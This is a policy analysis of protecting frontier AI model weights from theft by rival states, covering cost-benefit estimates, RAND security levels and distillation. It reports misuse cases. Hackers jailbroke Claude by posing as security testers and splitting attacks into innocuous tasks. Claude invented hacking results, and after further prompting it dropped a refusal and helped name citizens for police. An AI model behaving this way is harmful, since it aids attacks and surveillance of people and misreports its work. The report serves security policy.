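Whether misuse alone justifies state-proof security also depends on its cost and on the harm a leak would do. Let L be the average harm if a non-state actor gets the weights, C the extra yearly cost of the stronger security, and r the share of state thefts it prevents. The security pays for itself if:

r × s × q × L > C

Suppose it costs an extra $1 billion a year, including slower research, and prevents 80% of state thefts. With s at 20% and q at 5%, it is worth buying if L is more than $125 billion. L could be that high for a model that could help cause a pandemic. If a leak had a 2% chance of leading to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, L would be $200 billion.

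This table shows how large q would have to be for the security to break even under the same assumptions about its cost and effectiveness. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Average harm from a leak (L) | State theft 5% a year | State theft 20% a year | State theft 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| $200 billion | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| $1 trillion | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

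If a leak would do $50 billion of harm and states rarely succeed in stealing the model, preventing misuse would justify the cost of stronger security on its own only if at least half of the stolen copies leaked. If a leak would do $1 trillion of harm and the yearly chance of state theft is 20%, a leak rate below 1% would be enough. This calculation slightly understates the benefit because it leaves out thefts by criminals that the stronger security would also prevent.

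It overstates the benefit if a state can steal an equally dangerous model from another developer. If half of the states that one company stops steal from a competitor instead, r falls from 80% to 40% and every figure in the table doubles. State-proof security therefore does more to prevent misuse when one developer is clearly ahead, or when all the leading developers adopt it together.

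## What could a rival state do with stolen weights?

A state can do harm with a stolen model even if it never loses control of the weights. It can use the model directly, to break into computers, develop weapons, analyse intelligence, spy on people or spread propaganda, or it can use the model to build better AI. These are separate harms, though people often treat them as one because the same spies would steal the weights for both. A country whose own AI is a year behind could still use a stolen model to cut off a city's electricity. If it uses the model only to speed up its AI research, the harm depends on how much its position in the AI race improves.

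A rival state could use a stolen model directly as a weapon or tool of state power. This state weaponization would be a danger even if countries were not racing for a lead in AI. Both weaponization and the chance to gain ground in that race give spies a motive to steal weights. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

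### What does theft add?

States can use AI without stealing it. They can pay for a commercial service, often through accounts that hide who they are, or run an open-weight model or one of their own.

| | Paid access to a frontier model | Open-weight or home-grown model | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Up to the best released model | Usually somewhat lower | Up to the best unreleased model |
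| Refusals | Yes, though users can sometimes get around them | The state can remove them | The state can remove them |
| Foreign developer can watch and cut off the user | Yes | No | No |
| Rival state can use it on a classified network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who supplies the chips | The developer | The state | The state |

A state that now pays for access to a model would gain control and secrecy by stealing the weights. A state that runs an open-weight model already has both, so it would gain only a more capable model. Theft therefore matters most for tasks that need both secrecy and more capability than open-weight models have.

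Chinese military researchers have already faced this trade-off. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from a cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that runs entirely inside military networks. With stolen weights, they could have run the American model itself on those networks.

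The PLA also buys open-weight models for the same reason. A congressional investigation found a May 2026 notice asking for four Chinese model families that could work without an internet connection, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

Unlike the alternatives, stolen weights could also help a state attack a rival whose ministries and companies rely on the model. The state can search its copy for inputs that make the model misbehave, without the developer noticing the attempts, and could then use those inputs against the model's users.

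### Cyber operations

The best-documented case of state hacking with AI is the Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the hackers got Claude, a commercial model, to help them by saying they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

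Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same number of hackers can run roughly five to ten times as many operations.

The campaign succeeded against only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic eventually detected the activity and spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts. Hackers with stolen weights would still have to check for invented results, but they wouldn't need a cover story and Anthropic couldn't ban them.

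Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that automated more of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group also stole the software kit for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

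Anthropic links a group it caught using Claude for hacking to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Banning such a group from one model interrupts its work only until it finds another.

This kind of evidence over-represents states that use monitored services. Martin quotes David Agranovich, a former National Security Council official now at Google, as saying that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. Nobody sees as much of what hackers do when they run open-weight models.

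*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes two cases that outside security companies found. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government and took more than 2,500 personnel records, but investigators could not tell which model the attackers had used. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after using DeepSeek and other open-weight models for some of the work.

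The congressional investigation looked for a closer connection between the PLA and Chinese developers. An annex to its report says that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau is thought to handle cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

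IANS also describes a July 2026 notice in which the PLA asked for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" at a cyber operations training site. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, so their evidence shows what the PLA wants more clearly than what it has done.

The gap between frontier models and the open-weight models these groups already have has narrowed, which reduces how much a stolen model would add. In September 2026, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee, which ran the investigation with the House Select Committee on China, cites this finding.

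Open-weight models still lag behind the leading models in long cyberattacks. The security company Irregular found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the leading models did better. A stolen frontier model would probably help a state most in long operations against well-defended targets, which are also the operations it is most likely to want to keep secret.

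Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen was warning about threats to China and did not express any wish to obtain the models, but a spy agency whose head believes this has an obvious reason to want them.

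Martin also notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by September 2026 without a proportionate rise in attacks. One possible reason is that defenders are using the same models to find and fix flaws. If so, a stolen model is most dangerous before defenders have had time to make those fixes.

### Intelligence analysis and weapons

In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of military and intelligence tasks, and they give a rough idea of what a thief would gain over someone with an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes these results:

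| Task | Best closed model tested | Kimi K3, an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where someone took a photo (median error) | 37 km | 385 km |
| Finding someone's home from a week of posts (median error) | 20 km | 26 km |
| Simulated drone hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Simulated drone hits on a car moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |

In the drone tests, each model had to write software that used a small drone's camera to guide it to a vehicle. The model could revise the code after every flight. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by the company's Mythos models.

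A stolen model would do little to help a state that already runs Kimi K3 find people from their posts, but it would help much more with drone software. However, the drone tests were all simulated, and no model could consistently hit camouflaged or evasive vehicles. A real weapon also needs parts, factories and flight tests. Newer open-weight models have appeared since Kimi K3, so a stolen model's advantage may already be smaller.

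In intelligence work, speed may matter more than accuracy. Anthropic gave models about 37,000 words of simulated social media content and asked which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth watching. A human analyst would need around two and a half hours just to read that much, while Mythos Preview finished the task in about 11 minutes. An agency with large stores of data that nobody has time to read could benefit a lot from such a model, regardless of which country leads in AI.

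Hostile users have already tried some of this on Anthropic's own service. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. Trevithick's *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (2026) covers Claude's use in missile development. AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) lists a China-based case concerning Taiwan's air defences.

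Anyone who does military work on a commercial AI service risks revealing their plans to an American company, which can pass them to American authorities. A stolen copy removes this risk. Secrecy may therefore matter more to a military than removing the model's refusals, which users can sometimes get around anyway.

A stolen model would help a weapons of mass destruction program most in a country that has money but no established weapons laboratory. Anthropic's concern about models that replace scarce experts applies to governments as well as private groups.

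### Surveillance and influence

Governments have used AI extensively to watch people, mostly without stolen weights. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement for doing so. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) presents such cases as a sign that AI is making it easier for governments to spy on dissidents and journalists.

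Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished platform runs on local machines with a local model, so the ban didn't stop it. Mali's government needed a strong model to write the software and only a weaker one to run it. Stealing the strong model's weights would have helped the government little, except that Anthropic would not have found out.

Commercial safeguards have also been a weak barrier to surveillance. Anthropic found that Claude refused when Iranian units explicitly asked it to profile people, but helped with much of the software they needed for profiling. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a police report, then complied after further prompting and helped name ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

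Cost limits surveillance more than access to the best model does. Suppose a government monitored 25 million SIM cards, each producing a thousand tokens of text a day. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate, processing all of it with a large model would cost $125,000 a day, or about $46 million a year. The government could pay much less by using a small open-weight model to screen everything and pass on only the suspicious messages.

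A stolen model would also help influence operations, mainly by hiding them from the developer. Open-weight models can already write propaganda well, so the hard part is getting people to see and believe it. Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation ran about 300 fake social media accounts and used Claude to write testimony that did not mention the UAE, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

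### The value of a model that does research

The weights may not help much if a thief only wants to learn how to train better models. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture but few of the developer's methods. They would reveal more if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them. Selling access to the stolen model probably wouldn't be profitable either, since a state like Russia lacks the infrastructure to match OpenAI's prices.

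Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, treats training methods as a separate target. Some are only a few lines of code, which makes them even harder to guard than weights. A state that wants to learn from a developer might do better to steal its training methods than its weights.

A model that can do AI research is different, because a thief can use it to develop better models. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes its developer's research five times as fast, and argues that a lagging country could steal it and speed up its own research in the same way. The gain would grow over time, since each improved model could help build the next. A stolen hacking tool, by contrast, usually becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it exploits.

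Such a model will probably stay internal for at least a while, so a rival can't buy access to it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that this makes unreleased models the more serious target. These include models still in testing and specialised models that do research or produce training data for later models. A developer that waits until release to secure its weights properly would therefore leave its most valuable model exposed.

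A rival state that stole the weights may not speed up its research as much as the developer did, because, as Google argues, the weights are only part of what produces the speed-up. The rival would have to rebuild the software that assigns tasks to the model, runs experiments and checks the results. Its engineers would also need enough experience to notice when the model is wasting their time.

These obstacles may not delay a top rival for long. China has experienced AI developers, and Banerjee notes that a thief who can take the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets. The stolen model could also help write the missing software.

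### Computing power as a limit

A shortage of chips is a more lasting obstacle because spies can't copy chips. It limits AI research more than most direct uses of the stolen model, since research needs chips both to run the model and to test its ideas.

Let f be the share of research time that the model can speed up, such as the time spent thinking and writing code, and let k be how many times faster it makes that share. The rest of the time goes on waiting for experiments. The overall speed-up is:

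1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose the model makes thinking and coding ten times as fast. If a developer with plenty of chips spends 10% of its research time waiting for experiments, its research becomes about 5.3 times as fast. If a rival with few chips spends half its time waiting, its research becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast model could at most double its pace. These numbers are illustrative, and a very good model might find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, which would raise that limit.

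A thief's options also depend on how many copies of the model it can run. If a server with eight chips could run 50 AI agents at once, a spy agency could run 1,000 hacking agents on 160 chips. A research programme with 100,000 agents would need 16,000 chips to run them, plus more for its experiments. Export controls on chips might therefore seriously limit what a thief could do in AI research, but they are unlikely to stop a spy agency from getting 160 chips.

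A thief could get more out of its chips through distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the stolen model's outputs. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese companies could use distillation to get around American chip controls. They can already distil from paid services, but if they had the weights, nobody could ban them or limit how many questions they ask. They could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which carries more information than the text alone. The smaller model would usually lose some ability, though, which would probably matter most for hard research.

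### Which states would gain most?

A top rival such as China is best placed to use a stolen research model, because it has the engineers, data centres and companies to train the next model. It gains less from using the stolen model directly if its own models are close to the frontier. It also already has many skilled hackers and analysts, so AI agents would add proportionally less to its abilities.

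Smaller states could gain more from using a stolen model directly. They can already download open-weight models, but a stolen frontier model could stand in for specialists they don't have. In Mali, one consultant with Claude replaced an engineering team. CyberScoop says AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, and a government with few hackers would benefit in the same way. Most of these states would struggle to steal weights from a well-defended developer, but they might buy them from a more capable thief.

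Russia may be the most worrying case for direct use. Its intelligence services are among the world's best at breaking into computers, but its AI industry is much weaker than America's or China's. It could plausibly carry out a theft that most small states could not, and the stolen model would be a bigger improvement over its own models than over China's. Thiergart makes the related point that even if China caught up with the United States, other countries with strong hackers would still have reasons to attack American developers.

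### When is state weaponization a goal in its own right?

As with terrorists, theft by a state creates a new danger only if the stolen model can do something dangerous that the state's best alternative can't. Its alternatives include its own models, open-weight models and paid access to other models. It doesn't matter whether the state also trails the defender. If the state could already cause the harm using an alternative, protecting the weights can't prevent that harm, though it may still limit its scale.

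Cyber operations against power grids, hospitals and military networks meet this condition most clearly. The harm could be enormous, the best closed models are still better than open ones at long attacks, and a spy agency needs few chips. Weapons of mass destruction also qualify when a model can replace experts the state lacks. Drone guidance is a weaker case because the evidence comes from simulations, and factory capacity still limits how many drones a state can build.

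Surveillance and propaganda can do terrible harm, but they give little reason to strengthen the protection of frontier weights while open-weight models can handle most of the tasks involved. Routine intelligence analysis is an intermediate case, since a stolen model would mainly let an agency work faster and in secret on tasks it can already do.

So even a developer that doesn't care which country leads in AI should try to keep a model with the most dangerous cyber or weapons abilities from hostile states. SL3 would not be enough, because the thieves would be intelligence services, and even SL4 might not stop the strongest of them.

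## What does it take to keep weights from a top intelligence service?

A company could probably reach SL4, the security level meant to withstand leading intelligence services' routine operations, if it were willing to rebuild its data centres and slow down its research. SL5, the level meant to withstand the top states' highest-priority operations, would mean cutting the weights off from the internet. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

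### What states can do that criminals can't

RAND counts eight methods of attack that are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, though at least nine rows of its table fit that description. They involve:

- people, such as planting an agent among a developer's new employees or putting pressure on the company itself
- buildings and equipment, from slipping past entry controls and opening tamper-resistant hardware to taking a site by force
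- technical methods, such as planting weaknesses in security products, picking up the faint signals that computers give off, or reconstructing weights from a model's answers

States are also much better at some methods that criminals can attempt. These are some of the feasibility scores that RAND published, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a large stock of zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 |
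| Planting an agent as an employee | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical entry controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connections | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Picking up signals that equipment leaks | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The score of 1 for planting an employee may be too low for a patient group like Aum Shinrikyo, but few groups outside government could reliably plant one.

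SL5's main defence is an isolated network. The experts thought that a routine state operation would struggle to reach such a network but that a top-priority one would have a good chance. RAND counted a method as successful if it directly helped the attacker get the weights, even if it wasn't enough by itself. After reaching the network, the thief would still have to get a very large file out.

A developer can't make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another. Excellent network security, for example, is little use if a planted employee can carry the weights out on a disk.

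### How SL4 works and what it costs

Under SL4, the weights exist only inside protected setups, which can be as small as one server or as large as a data centre. The developer controls every connection between a setup and the outside world and routes it through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could offer this, so a developer that rents its computers would need a special arrangement or its own building.

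SL4 also limits how much data can leave. A physical constraint, such as a low-bandwidth cable, enforces the limit, so a thief who controls all the software still can't exceed it. RAND tentatively suggests a cap of 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to get out.

A cap that low could make it hard to serve customers. If the weights take up two terabytes, the setup could send out 100 gigabytes a year. That is about three kilobytes, or roughly 500 English words, a second for all users together. A large company could run many protected setups, but a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different part of the weights from each and have the whole model in a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they would greatly harm legitimate use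 without stopping a thief.

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. The weights stay encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, which creates the key and never releases it. The processor runs only approved code, and that code can output the model's answers but not its weights, so even an administrator with full control of the server can't read the weights. RAND found overwhelming agreement that this would be a major improvement. But the versions available for AI chips in 2024 didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip, and RAND requires the technique only "when available".

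SL4's four independent layers of defence matter most against a state with many zero-days. Suppose the state can break any given layer half the time. One attempt in four would get through SL3's two layers, one in 16 through SL4's four, and one in 256 through SL5's eight.

As at SL3, a shared weakness makes extra layers less effective than this calculation suggests. If there is also a 2% chance that a single weakness, such as a planted employee with very broad access, lets an attacker through every layer, about 8% of attempts get through four layers and 2.4% get through eight. Adding more layers can't bring the figure below 2%, so a developer may gain more by removing shared weaknesses than by adding a ninth layer.

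SL4 would also change how people work:

- Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to spot and block a malicious one.
- Nobody can bring a phone or laptop near the protected machines.
- Popular machine learning software would probably fail the security review, because it relies on so much outside code. The developer would have to secure it at great effort or write its own.
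- Employees with direct access to the weights go through a reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel.
- The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of state-level hacking, and can veto decisions about products and networks.

A company in a close race would find the veto especially hard to accept, because SL4 calls for putting leak prevention ahead of speed.

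### What SL5 adds

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Separate machines with a few controlled connections | A fully isolated network, or sealed hardware modules |
| What can leave | About 5% of the weights' size a year | From the isolated network, at most 50 gigabytes a month, with several people approving each transfer |
| Software and hardware | Strictly reviewed | Made in-house or supplied by extremely reliable sources |
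| Physical access | Constant guarding, with no individual or pair able to enter without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works on the system alone |
| Independent layers | 4 | 8 |

Researchers who need direct access to the weights would have to work at the isolated site, because SL5 allows outside connections only for essential production uses. Any disk that leaves the site can hold at most about 1% of the weights. If a vital service fails, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the problem, even if customers have to wait. SL5 also rules out any backup route to the encryption keys, so a developer that loses a key can't recover the data that key protects.

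Serving customers would require a device that doesn't exist yet. RAND proposes a tamper-proof module that holds the weights permanently and lets people use or fine-tune the model in limited ways, but never outputs the weights. Organisations already use similar hardware for small secrets, such as the master keys used to verify websites' identities. An AI model is much harder to fit into one because it runs across many chips that must exchange data quickly. RAND knew of no working version and left many design questions open.

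SL5 requires trusted suppliers because someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass protections that the developer adds later. The developer would have to vet every supplier continuously and might have to wait for approved chips while its competitors bought the newest ones.

These measures protect the weights but do not fully protect training methods, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, also exist in conversations, documents and people's memories. Protecting those from top states could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would disrupt daily work even more than securing the weights.

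### Would a state make a frontier model a top priority?

Any leading developer should expect routine state operations. A top intelligence service can run more than 100 of them a year, so attacking six frontier developers once each would use about 6% of that capacity.

If a top-priority operation cost RAND's maximum of $1 billion and had a 20% chance of success, the stolen model would have to be worth at least $5 billion to the state to justify the attempt. If the model were worth only about $100 million, Banerjee's figure, a $1 billion operation would lose money even if it succeeded, but a $10 million routine operation would break even with a 10% chance of success. A model that could do most of a leading company's AI research might be worth far more than $5 billion.

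States have tried to steal technology in that price range. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, and China still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using them to reach others. The US government had strong reasons to protect the plans, but their security depended on a long chain of companies, as an AI developer's security does.

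An intelligence service can spend years on a top-priority operation, while a frontier model may be the best in the world for only a few months. A state would therefore probably target the developer rather than a particular model, infiltrating it early and waiting. If the developer upgrades to SL5 only after it has trained a model that can automate research, spies may already be in its network or on its staff.

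So SL4 makes sense for a model that is only modestly better than what a rival already has. If a model could automate AI research, its developer should assume that at least one state will make stealing it a top priority, and SL4 is by RAND's definition too weak to stop such an attempt.

### Can anyone stop a top-priority operation?

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet keep the weights of an internet-connected model from a top intelligence service. It estimated that developing and installing the missing protections might take around five years, or until about 2029, and urged developers to start soon.

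Besides timing, its experts disagreed about how much security is enough, with views ranging from SL3 being enough against everyone to nothing being enough against OC5. They argued most about the measures that would most damage productivity and company culture. They also disagreed about which measures provide most of the protection, which makes it hard for a developer to choose a less burdensome subset.

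SL3 is probably not enough to keep weights from a top intelligence service. RAND lists serious breaches at US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had strong reasons to invest in security. Many of its national security experts also said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone relying on public cases will therefore underestimate what states can do.

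The most pessimistic view also seems too strong. The hardware security modules that protect website master keys suggest that people can use a secret constantly without exposing it, and weights are easier to contain than a password because they are so large. Imperfect security can also help. If a theft costs $1 billion instead of $10 million, even the richest states can attempt only a few.

This disagreement affects how much a developer should spend on security. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that SL3 is already enough, a 30% chance that nothing would work, and a 50% chance that SL5 is both necessary and effective. The expected benefit of SL5 is then half of what it would be if that last case were certain. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, that may still be enough to justify the spending.

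### Work on SL5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. The Task Force wants to give developers the option of SL5 without asking them to adopt it now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, says a developer should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

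In March 2026 the group published a preliminary draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, close to RAND's estimate, and focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

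The draft's network has no connection to the outside world, so the company can use a protected model internally but can't offer it to the public. The Task Force expects such models to be most valuable for research inside the company, and the draft is intended mainly for AI labs approaching fully automated research. A developer that wanted to sell access to the same model would need something like RAND's sealed module.

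Within this network, the machines that hold the weights sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there, because all code must first be tested and digitally signed. AI-designed experiments run elsewhere in the network, in confined environments, so researchers can still try new ideas quickly. The network can also include offices in cities such as San Francisco if they meet the same physical standards. This addresses Thiergart's 2025 concern that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

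Some of the draft's requirements may clash with how developers build models:

- **Training across several sites.** Each enclave has to stay in one building, and transfers above its data limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several data centres might have to stop. One speculative alternative is for couriers to carry updates between the sites once a day.
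- **Leaking signals.** Racks that hold the weights need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal to one ten-billionth. The Task Force hasn't settled whether they need that much.
- **Outside data.** Attackers can hide harmful instructions in training data or code, so everything that enters needs screening. Nobody yet has a screening method that works reliably against sophisticated attackers.

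Chips may be the biggest obstacle to the schedule. Designers have to build security features into a chip before production, and developing those features takes years. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate central processor for some of their protection, and that commercial security designs did not cover physical attacks. They leave open whether suitable chips will be ready in time. *AI Security Priorities* lists confidential computing and a tamper-proof weight module among the ten most important pieces of unfinished work.

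The Task Force has moved on to building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the Task Force's engineers by MATS, an AI safety research programme.

The US government has begun with more basic standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. The law firm Wiley calls the draft's recommendations basic in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, so officials are at least discussing both.

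### How well do developers protect weights from states now?

Developers publish little about this, so the best-known estimates come from people who have worked with them. The former Anthropic employee guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. If both were right, the typical developer advanced less than one level in 15 months.

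These are informal estimates, and even the newer one is 18 months old. Developers have probably improved since then. For example, OpenAI's stricter isolation and encryption for Astra resemble parts of SL4. But Cathedral's intrusion in October 2026 suggests that Anthropic still fell short of SL3's requirements for suppliers. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the best developers are near SL3 with some SL4 measures, which would leave their weights exposed to a determined state.

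The Institute for Security and Technology also expects that, without a special effort, AI will reach the thresholds for automated research before any developer reaches SL5. In that case, the models that most need SL5 would lack it for at least their first months.

### What only governments can supply

Companies can pay for guards, buildings and encryption themselves, but they need government help with several parts of SL5.

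**Threat intelligence.** A developer may not know that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it, even if its own country's intelligence agencies have seen the plans. Governments would have to share that information quickly and give some company staff the security clearances to receive it.

**Background checks.** The Task Force's draft uses a private version of the SF-86, the disclosure form for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. The Task Force doubts that this is enough to find a foreign agent, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Collecting the forms also creates a new danger, because a spy who stole them could use them for blackmail. Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million records from US government personnel files that contained this kind of information.

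The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the Task Force's draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Access to a government programme for trusted chip manufacturing is restricted in the same way.

**Realistic tests and physical defence.** Private testers can't legally imitate everything a foreign service might do. A company's guards can't be expected to hold off a military unit. The experts rated the feasibility of an armed break-in at 4 out of 5 for an OC5 operation.

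In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year US programme to provide much of this. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, and developers would have to fix serious problems quickly. The government would first pay for small secure sites that can run models but not train them. These sites could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out to be more dangerous than its developer expected. Later, the government would own and operate full-scale sites in partnership with companies.

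The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, though much of that would presumably buy computing capacity developers need anyway. Nevo argues that companies won't build them alone, because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less on security. The former Anthropic employee made a similar argument and guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget.

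Ordinary government security rules would suit AI companies poorly. Thiergart says that US clearances take too long, that many key researchers aren't US citizens, and that restricting information as strictly as secret government programmes do, by dividing it among staff, would slow research too much. If a country excluded its foreign researchers to protect its lead, that could reduce the lead more than theft would.

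Government ownership would also give officials physical control over the most powerful models. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. A developer that moved its weights into a government building would protect them better from foreign spies, but it would have to trust its own government not to take or misuse them.

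## How much of a lead does protecting weights preserve?

Perfect protection of model weights would probably preserve only a few months of lead over China, and none for some models. A rival that never gets the weights can still do its own research, train its models on the developer's outputs, learn the developer's methods, hire people who know them, or download another company's model. Protecting the weights therefore preserves only the time that stealing them would have saved over these other routes.

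### Catching up without stealing weights

A rival can eventually produce an equal model through its own research, however well the developer guards the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival with half the computing power that went into a frontier model could match it about eight months later without buying more chips, as long as it kept up with improvements in methods.

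Chinese developers seem able to do this kind of work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3. The two differ mainly in the later stages of training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot says it used much more reinforcement learning in those stages, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

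A company can also start from a model that someone else has published. The American company Anysphere built its main coding model on a base model from Moonshot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A Chinese company could do the same with an American open-weight model, and the developers of closed models could not stop it.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, without needing access to their old employer's servers. Rivals can also buy some of what they need. Bot Mutiny mentions a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese AI companies.

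### The US case on distillation

Distillation requires only a model's answers. Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech models. Developers now often use distillation to make training data, as Toner (2026) explains in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They might ask a strong model for thousands of worked solutions to coding problems, then train their own model on them.

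Weight security can't prevent distillation while the developer sells access to the model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability this way, others can distil it from that developer's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Caixin Global (2026). If Claude's answers averaged 750 words, they would total about 72 gigabytes. Under RAND's suggested SL4 limit on outgoing data, a two-terabyte model could output that much in under nine months, while its weights would take 20 years to leak.

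In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI set out the US government's case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), probably with the Chinese government's awareness, have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

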